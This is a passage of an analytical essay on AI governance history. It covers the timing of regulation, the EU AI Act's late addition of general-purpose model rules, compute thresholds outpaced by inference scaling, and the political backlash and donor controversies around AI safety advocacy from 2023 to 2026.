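The argument's strength depends on how hard it is to revise a rule and whether legislators will get another chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good rule brings 10 units of benefit, a rule built on the wrong concept does 10 units of harm, and today's concept has a 60% chance of being right.

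- If nobody can ever revise the rule, passing it now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 units.
- If legislators can swap a bad rule for a good one at a cost of 3 units, passing it now is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (10 − 3) = 8.8 units.
- Waiting until the right concept is clear is worth 10 units times the chance that legislators will still be willing to act.

Waiting therefore beats the permanent rule if that chance is above 20%, but it beats the revisable rule only if the chance is above 88%. *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments* describes how people who recommend waiting often assume they can still act later. Under Kingdon's theory, that assumption is risky because most policy windows close unused.

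### How the EU rewrote its bill

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The draft sorted AI by use and listed eight high-risk areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Providers of high-risk systems would have to document their design and training data, describe foreseeable risks, and build in limits that the system could not override. The Commission could later add uses to the list, but only within the eight areas.

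Lee and Chaudhry wrote in *Obligations for general-purpose AI models* that the draft was "conspicuously devoid" of references to general-purpose AI. The 2021 forum guide reported a common complaint that every definition in the draft assumed specialised, narrow systems. A model like GPT-3 fits such a law badly because its developer has not chosen a use, and a firm that later uses it to screen job applicants does not know how the developer trained it. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, compared the problem to fitting a square peg into a round hole.

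Advocates noticed the gap more than a year before ChatGPT. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, recalls that the Future of Life Institute and others raised it in a public consultation in August 2021. Uuk works for the institute and helped shape the eventual rules, so the account is not neutral. But *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk*, from Tech Policy Press, also dates the first calls to regulate foundation models to that month.

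But the first response was to exempt general-purpose AI. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of member states' governments, proposed a new Article 52a. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) shows that the article treated a general-purpose system as having no intended purpose, so the Act would not apply until somebody put the system to a high-risk use. That person, not the developer, would then be responsible. Uuk presents the article as an early sign that general-purpose AI might need separate treatment. Some people in the community preferred the exemption to forcing general models under rules designed for other products.

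France took over the presidency of the EU Council in 2022 and pushed for a separate approach to general-purpose AI. The Future of Life Institute kept up the pressure, and its *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) came out in August, three months before ChatGPT. By late 2022 the member states had agreed that providers of general-purpose systems should have some duties. In June 2023, after ChatGPT had made the subject urgent, the European Parliament went further and proposed a tiered regime for foundation models.

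The disagreement lasted almost until negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023. A note from the Council of the EU late that year set the Council's Article 4b beside the Parliament's Article 28b and included another compromise proposal. According to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*, France, Germany and Italy still opposed the presidency's approach days before the final round of talks was due to start on 6 December.

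Under the deal, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, inform the companies that build on it, follow copyright law and summarise its training data. Providers of open-source models have lighter duties. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate and attack their models to find weaknesses, report serious incidents and protect against hackers.

### What the late change cost, and what the draft made possible

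The late change left the Act with two designs. Most of it regulates AI systems according to their intended purpose, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, notes that the Act uses the term AI "models" only in the general-purpose part. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, cites legal research that finds the two parts poorly joined: developers of general models have duties, but it is still largely unsettled who is responsible for harm when someone else deploys one.

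Legislators also left much of the detail for later. Nearly a thousand stakeholders helped draft a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. More than 20 companies signed it, but Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. The general-purpose duties started to apply in August 2025, though models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties until August 2026, three years and eight months after ChatGPT's release. Drafting the right rules in 2021 might have shortened that delay, although nobody then knew what a test for dangerous capabilities should look like.

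On the other hand, a draft built on the wrong concept turned out to be much more useful than no draft. The EU reached a political agreement on frontier models 53 weeks after ChatGPT came out. It could do so because it already had a bill, a schedule and negotiators who knew the subject and only had to agree on an additional regime. Congress started 2023 with none of these. The Act also created the European AI Office, the sole enforcer of the general-purpose rules, which had more than 125 staff by July 2026.

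The Future of Life Institute's part in this is direct evidence about earlier spending. It had only about four people in non-technical AI work, and it used its early presence in Brussels to argue against the prevailing idea rather than entrench it. Uuk cannot show how much difference the institute made, because others were making the same argument, but a larger organisation would probably have pushed in the same direction.

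The EU case is weaker evidence about a finished law, because ChatGPT arrived while the text was still open. If the Act had passed early in 2022, critics would have had to reopen it, and according to the 2021 forum guide, the EU rarely makes major changes to its flagship laws on data protection and chemicals. The guide's author doubted that the Commission would hold back if AI were visibly transforming society, so a revision would still have been possible. The danger of fixing policy around old ideas was smaller still in the United States, because earlier spending there was much more likely to produce drafts and experienced staff than a statute.

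### Which early ideas lasted

| Idea from before ChatGPT | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Regulate AI through computing hardware | Became export controls in 2022 and reporting rules in 2023 |
| Have governments measure what AI systems can do | Became the work of the AI safety institutes |
| Regulate AI only by its intended use | Needed a second set of rules for general-purpose models |
| Release a model in stages to slow its spread | Encouraged others to copy it, in Clark's view |
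| Prepare for a state laboratory to lead | Private companies built the leading models |
| Put autonomous weapons at the centre | Still a serious subject, but largely separate; the EU Act leaves out military AI |

The ideas that lasted were those that depended least on what a dangerous system would look like. Large AI systems of almost any design need a lot of chips, and a government that can measure capabilities can also measure ones it didn't expect. The 2019 announcement of GPT-2 called for governments to track AI's effects and its growing abilities, which is the recommendation Clark still felt confident about five years later.

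Holding back GPT-2 did much worse. Clark suspects that it provoked several groups into building and releasing similar models to prove OpenAI wrong. He also doubts that stricter control could have worked for long. By his generous estimate, training GPT-2 cost $100,000 in 2019 and $500 in 2024, a 200-fold fall. Regulators enforcing a law to keep such models out of circulation would soon have had to police almost anyone with a small budget.

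Policy based on hardware has its own problems. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect finished training a model with 10 billion parameters on computers in different countries. Clark's newsletter, Import AI (2024), noted that many policies assume frontier training will happen in a few large centres. The model was far smaller than the leading ones, so it suggested that this assumption might fail later but did not show that it was already wrong.

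### Paying for people instead of rules

Spending on people commits a field to much less than spending on a particular rule. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord explained why in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. He argued that people are "nearsighted" about distant threats, so someone who spends a decade on the safety of self-improving AI may discover that they chose the wrong risk or the wrong part of it. Influence, money and committed supporters keep their value because people can redirect them. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done early was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work that helped a movement grow or change direction might be worth ten times as much. These were guesses, but Open Philanthropy went on to spend roughly as they would suggest.

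The careers guide *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation* likewise told newcomers to spend their first few years learning how government works and meeting people "rather than pushing for a specific proposal". Open Philanthropy also wrote in 2020 that its concern with transformative AI did not assume any particular architecture.

People and institutions can still become resistant to change. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* listed growth among its main examples of steps that are hard to undo, because a movement can hardly shrink without damaging itself. A larger field in 2019 would have had more specialists in subjects such as autonomous weapons, and some of them would have defended their specialities.

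But the staff who were there in 2019 adapted fairly well. CSET's early work on chips informed export controls, and RAND's researchers proposed a reporting threshold for large models within months of ChatGPT. Also, most of the extra money in a realistic head start would have arrived between 2019 and 2022, after GPT-2 and mostly after GPT-3, so new recruits would have had language models to study.

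Bullock makes the current version of this argument. He and Winter want governments to build capacity before regulating heavily, including expert staff, protection for whistleblowers and reports from companies on what they know. He notes that Britain's AI Security Institute has ten times the funding of its American counterpart. He concedes that libertarians may expect a government with new powers to imagine reasons to use them, and he cannot promise that agencies will never misuse those powers.

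### The rules of 2023 aged too

Policymakers who waited until 2023 still chose a concept that became outdated. The EU's threshold for systemic risk, 10^25 training operations, and the 10^26 threshold in Biden's order are both based on the assumption that training determines what a model can do.

In 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Its results on a difficult mathematics test improved as it used more computing power on each question. Computation of this kind, which happens when somebody runs a model instead of when a company trains it, is called inference. Ord drew on earlier research suggesting that ten times as much inference often improves performance as much as 3 to 10 times as much training. His rule of thumb, in powers of ten, is:

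effective training = actual training + 0.7 × increase in inference

A model trained with 10^24 operations falls below both thresholds. If its user multiplies inference by 10,000 (10^4), the formula gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model performs about as well as one trained with 10^27 operations, which would be above both thresholds. A model just under the EU's threshold would need only about 27 times the usual inference to match one trained with 10^26 operations, since 1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43 and 10^1.43 ≈ 27.

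The formula is rough. The benefit varies greatly by task and is largest where answers can be checked, as in mathematics and programming. Many methods also stop improving at some point, though OpenAI showed its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much computation as its smallest reasoning model. In early 2025, Ord thought OpenAI's research assistant, built on o3, might already outperform a system pre-trained with 10^26 operations while staying below that threshold itself. The effect on the rules is less clear if companies mainly use inference to produce better training data, because training runs could then start growing again.

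Counting inference as well would be difficult. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) points out that several organisations may run the same agent without knowing about each other, and that one agent may reuse results another has stored. Ord makes the more basic objection that a training threshold identifies a dangerous object, whereas a threshold that included inference would depend on what somebody was doing with it. Legislators who adopted such a threshold would move back towards regulating uses, the approach critics had attacked in the Commission's 2021 draft.

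Control of chips may hold up better than training thresholds. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) predicts that companies with a lot of computing power will keep their advantage if inference scaling continues to work. But inference is easier than training to spread across many sites, so watching the largest data centres would reveal less.

Ord's warning came out in early 2025, but the California and New York laws signed later that year, and the FRONTIER Act after them, still use the old threshold of 10^26. This is probably the clearest example of lock-in in AI governance so far, and the threshold dates from 2023, after ChatGPT's release.

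Legislators may have lacked a better test. Ansari still considers training thresholds useful for initially sorting models, but found in September 2026 that the main regimes in the EU, the United States and Britain all ignored inference. Ansari also assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference. Commercial providers already had the basic technology for 15, but none would work adequately against a capable state that was running the model itself.

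## Did the influence gained in 2023 provoke an avoidable backlash?

Some of the opposition to AI safety rules that grew after 2023 was avoidable, but probably not most of it. Investors and AI companies had so much money at stake that they would have fought binding rules whoever proposed them. But advocates helped their opponents by alarming open-source developers and by depending on one donor network that critics could present as a conspiracy.

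Berger had expected some opposition, but wrote in March 2025 that he "didn't predict this degree of countermobilization against safety". He wondered whether advocates had made "avoidable oversteps" that contributed to it, and whether the community could realistically have prepared better for a more hostile debate, but he didn't answer either question.

### From a state bill to a campaign against the donors

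In late 2023 the community's critics were mostly journalists, academics and a few legislators who objected to its influence in Washington. California's Senate Bill 1047, introduced in February 2024, gave investors and software developers a specific proposal to oppose. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against it, and so did Meta, which publishes the weights of many of its models.

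The original bill required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. A company that runs its model only on its own servers can do that, but a developer who has published the weights cannot, because other people have copies. Senator Wiener later limited the requirement to copies under the developer's control, but by then many open-source developers saw the bill as a threat to their way of working. Berger thinks the original version mobilised some "thoughtful and influential opponents" of regulation, and that the opposition of open-source advocates has been damaging.

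The attacks on the funding network reached Congress about two weeks before Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. On 13 September 2024, Ted Cruz of the Senate Commerce Committee wrote to RAND and described Open Philanthropy as the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI. That was wrong, since Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. Cruz also noted that Matheny sat on the board of the Horizon Institute, and he gave RAND two weeks to name everyone on its staff who had been paid by another organisation since January 2021. He argued that the executive order would protect powerful, established AI companies. Deborah Raji had made a similar argument about licensing a year earlier, from a very different political position.

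Trump's return to office in January 2025 put people who shared this view in the White House. That November, David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of billionaires (Roytburg 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups and traced much of their money to a few donors: Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX, and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Weiss-Blatt put their combined spending at more than $1 billion and called Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest donor.

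The total is plausible, since Open Philanthropy alone had given the field roughly $850 million by the end of 2025. But much of the money had paid for technical research, training and think tanks, whereas Sacks claimed it had bought a publicity campaign. His other evidence was a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% of Americans. The two countries differ in so many other ways that the poll is almost no evidence of the effect of donations.

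Open Philanthropy replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" and saw enormous potential in AI. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, gave Roytburg a better counterargument. If the billionaire donors had manufactured public opinion, it would reflect the dangers they talk about, but most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs.

The spending alleged in these attacks has grown faster than the actual spending. In 2026 the Bull Moose Project put the donor network's spending at $5.9 billion, with another $37.8 billion pledged, and the *New York Post* repeated those figures. The Pixel Envy blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called the newspaper's account deceptive. According to Smith, Coefficient Giving has given away about $7 billion since 2011 to all its causes, including global health and farm animal welfare, so the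 $5.9 billion probably includes a lot of money that had nothing to do with AI.

### Election money and the fight over state laws

Industry opponents also began spending on elections. In August 2025 a network of super PACs called Leading the Future started with about $100 million, roughly four times what Open Philanthropy had given to AI governance in 2022. (A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates.) Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors. The network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws.

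A rival network, Public First, appeared a few months later to support stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei gave it $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that the money did not go to elections.

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026. By Stan's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge counted $21.3 million in all. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated Bores without getting an opponent of laws like the RAISE Act into Congress.

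AI super PACs on both sides spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. By late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election, which Sledge attributes to growing public hostility towards AI. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive general election race was $4.8 million, for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

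Efforts to override state laws have not done much better so far. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed that provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The bipartisan House draft of June 2026, reported by Roll Call, would have overridden state AI laws for three years, but its sponsors later narrowed it.

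Since December 2025, the privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt to override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC and the catastrophic-risk community worry mainly about different harms, but both want states to keep the power to regulate. The issue is still unresolved. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) suggests that the Democrats' victory could bring a federal standard without making state laws uniform.

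### What would have happened anyway

The cryptocurrency industry is the best comparison for judging how much of the backlash was inevitable. White (2026) calculated in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that crypto super PACs spent about $170 million on the same elections, more than twice the AI total. Leading the Future copied the largest of them, Fairshake, which built up a huge fund and used it to punish candidates who wanted stricter rules and reward friendly ones in both parties. The crypto companies had not been provoked by philanthropists worried about human extinction. They faced costly regulation and had the money to fight it, and so did AI investors.

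France, Germany and Italy also resisted binding rules for general-purpose models in late 2023, before California's bill existed, and there was far less Open Philanthropy money in Europe. France later hosted the follow-up to the Bletchley summit, renamed it the AI Action Summit and, in Berger's words, "sidelined safety discussions". French leaders had a national AI company to protect and wanted investment. Better-worded proposals in Sacramento seem unlikely to have changed their minds.

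The wording of a proposal still affected who opposed it. Anthropic and Governor Newsom accepted Wiener's second bill, which was weaker than his first. But careful drafting could not win over investors who wanted almost no regulation. Leading the Future spent millions against Bores six months after New York's governor signed a softened RAISE Act.

### What safety researchers thought the field had done wrong

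For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked, among other things, whether the community had made any big mistakes. McLean chose them for their varied opinions and backgrounds, their seniority, and how easy they were to reach. The interviews were semi-structured, so the questions varied somewhat.

| Mistake | Interviewees who raised it, out of 17 |
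|---|---|
| Relying too much on abstract theoretical arguments | 9 |
| Being too insular | 8 |
| Communicating badly with the wider world | 6 |
| Helping to bring about the leading AI companies | 5 |
| Deferring too much to a few leading thinkers | 4 |
| Being too close to the AI companies | 3 |
| Calling for a pause in AI development | 3 |
| Neglecting public outreach and policy | 3 |

Each count is a minimum, because the subjects did not come up in every interview. All 17 interviewees accepted to some degree that AI might threaten human existence. Several criticised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but nobody from the institute was available. The interviews show which weaknesses people inside the field had noticed before their opponents organised, but they ended in the month Wiener introduced his first bill, so they cannot show what researchers thought of the later backlash.

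Insularity is the most relevant of these. Adam Gleave, a technical safety researcher, argued that people in AI ethics want many of the same things, including more testing and independent audits. He thought the two groups should cooperate, as bird conservationists and people worried about sea levels do. Ben Cottier wanted compromises with open-source advocates, and thought the field should have prepared clearer arguments and replies before AI risk became a mainstream subject. Such an alliance might have caught the problem with the shutdown clause before the bill became public.

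Richard Ngo made a similar criticism to Weiss-Blatt's, but from a sympathetic position. He thought the field was too inclined to seek power by raising large sums, pursuing influence inside companies and governments, favouring people who shared its concerns when hiring and making grants, and keeping information secret. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether ambition motivates such behaviour. He recommended openness, competence and informing the public, which would have required the community to give up some of the quiet access it had in 2023. Rethink Priorities' restrictions on its survey and its database of policy ideas, however well meant, were examples of the secrecy he described.

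The interviewees disagreed about what to say in public. Four thought that some people pushed views that were too extreme or strange. David Krueger thought instead that people were too afraid of phrases like "AI might take over", which get attention and convey the concern clearly. Three criticised calls for a pause and one supported them. A funder who had paid for much more public communication in 2021 would therefore have had to take sides or pay for contradictory messages.

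### Wytham Abbey

The purchase of Wytham Abbey, an events venue near Oxford, shows that spending too freely can do harm. Open Philanthropy helped the charity Effective Ventures buy it for workshops, retreats and conferences, to save the expense and trouble of hiring private venues. As Berger wrote in March 2024, FTX's promises had lowered Open Philanthropy's standard for grants by the time of the purchase.

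Open Philanthropy had some protection against a financial mistake. It had agreed with Effective Ventures beforehand that it would ask for a sale if the venue proved not to be worth the cost, and by March 2024 it had asked. People used the building for events, and the sale proceeds would go to Effective Ventures' running costs and other projects.

It had no such protection for other people's reputations. Berger had thought the purchase was not a serious risk to Open Philanthropy, so he did not think it was his to stop. He missed that critics could parody the building as an "effective altruist castle" and use it as a symbol of hypocrisy. Since then he has wanted a higher bar for grants that might look extravagant, though he also warned that fear of embarrassment can stop an organisation from deciding anything.

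A policy analyst's salary is much harder to ridicule than an abbey, so the episode is a weak argument against earlier spending on governance. But modest grants drew attacks too. By late 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner, which still described them as a "small army" serving effective altruism. The article connected one fellow to a bill by Senator Jim Banks that would give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. It presented no evidence that the fellow had helped write the bill, and Banks's office did not reply.

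FTX did more lasting damage than the abbey. Open Philanthropy never took money from FTX or its Future Fund, as Berger stressed, but three years after the fraud came to light, Sacks still named Bankman-Fried and Moskovitz together as backers of the same plot. The Future Fund was also the closest the field had come to a second very large donor. More funders would have made the field less dependent on Open Philanthropy, but its hurry to find them made it less able to notice problems with any one of them.

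### A larger network or a broader one?

Faster spending before 2023 would have barely changed the economic stakes, since investors would have had the same reasons to resist regulation. It could have improved the proposals if it had paid for lawyers and for meetings with open-source developers. Its effect on the third cause of the backlash, reliance on one donor, would have depended on who provided the money.

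If Open Philanthropy had doubled its own grants, the network would have been larger and just as concentrated. Politico would have had more fellows to write about in October 2023, and a reporter might have found the story a year or two earlier. An earlier attack might have done less harm, because few people cared about AI policy before ChatGPT and the network might have had time to answer the complaints. But it might also have scared away the congressional offices and think tanks on which the strategy relied.

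Bringing in other donors would have been a better defence. But Open Philanthropy began working with other donors in earnest only in 2024, when they supplied about 15% of the money it raised or directed, according to Berger. In 2025 they supplied about a fifth, or more than $200 million of over $1 billion, according to Coefficient Giving. Both figures cover all causes, so the share for AI governance may differ. An earlier effort would also have faced a shortage of willing donors.

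Supporters of the network can fairly reply that having one donor does not mean having one opinion. Berger cited two groups of grantees that reached opposite conclusions about biological weapons. One found that language models could help people with little training develop new pathogens, while RAND reported that the models of the time did not increase the risk. A funder that wanted to spread fear would hardly have paid for the second study. But disagreement among grantees does not answer the complaint about dependence, because they all still need the same funder to renew their grants.

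The donors now arriving may not solve the problem. Many of them will have made their money at Anthropic, and critics have already shifted their attacks to that connection. In September 2026 the Washington Examiner published Crozier (2026), *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. Smith put a similar impression to Berger, who answered, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." Money from people who own shares in an AI company makes the field less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna, but it gives some support to the old accusation that safety advocates serve the companies. Funders with no stake in AI, such as the Hewlett Foundation, would have answered both complaints better, but the field had very few.
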